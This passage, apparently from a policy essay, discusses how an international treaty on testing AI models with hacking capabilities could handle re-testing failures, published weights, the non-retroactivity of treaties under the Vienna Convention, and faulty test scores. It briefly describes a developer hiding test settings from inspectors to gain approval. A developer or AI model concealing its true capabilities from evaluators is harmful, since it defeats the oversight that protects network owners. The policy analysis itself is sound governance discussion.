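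For models already published, the most useful duties are those that help others defend against them. If such a model fails re-testing, the treaty could require its developer's state to notify the other parties at once and share the test records showing which attacks succeeded, so that network owners could fix those weaknesses. This would not remove the danger, and some parties might use the records for their own attacks.

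### Whether a lawful release can become a breach

Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty normally does not bind a state in relation to acts that took place, or situations that ended, before it entered into force. A new edition of a protocol would presumably follow the same principle unless the treaty said otherwise. A party would then not be in breach for having approved a model before the new edition took effect, but it could be in breach for letting the model run on a company's servers after the deadline, because that situation is continuing.

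Publishing weights looks more like a completed act. In its 2001 commentary on state responsibility, the International Law Commission said that an act doesn't continue merely because its effects last. A government could therefore argue that it had broken no rule, even while strangers used the model to break into networks. This outcome seems fair to a developer who passed an honest test, but it gives anyone who expects to fail the protocol's next edition a reason to publish quickly. The treaty could close this gap by requiring any weights published after the release of a draft edition to pass the tests in both the current edition and the draft.

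Approval under the old protocol should also not protect a company that acted in bad faith, for example if its own records showed that its model had scored 70 percent with settings it hid from inspectors. Inspectors would need the company's internal test logs to prove this.

Developers also need protection from faulty tests. METR's March correction lowered its estimates, so a model that exceeded a limit by 10 percent in February might have passed a month later. A treaty body should restore approval in such cases without requiring a new application. It is less clear whether the body should also pay for lost business. A fund large enough to compensate a leading developer would cost far more than all the testing, but without one, a government whose company lost a model's approval to a scoring error would have good reason to resist the next edition of the protocol.
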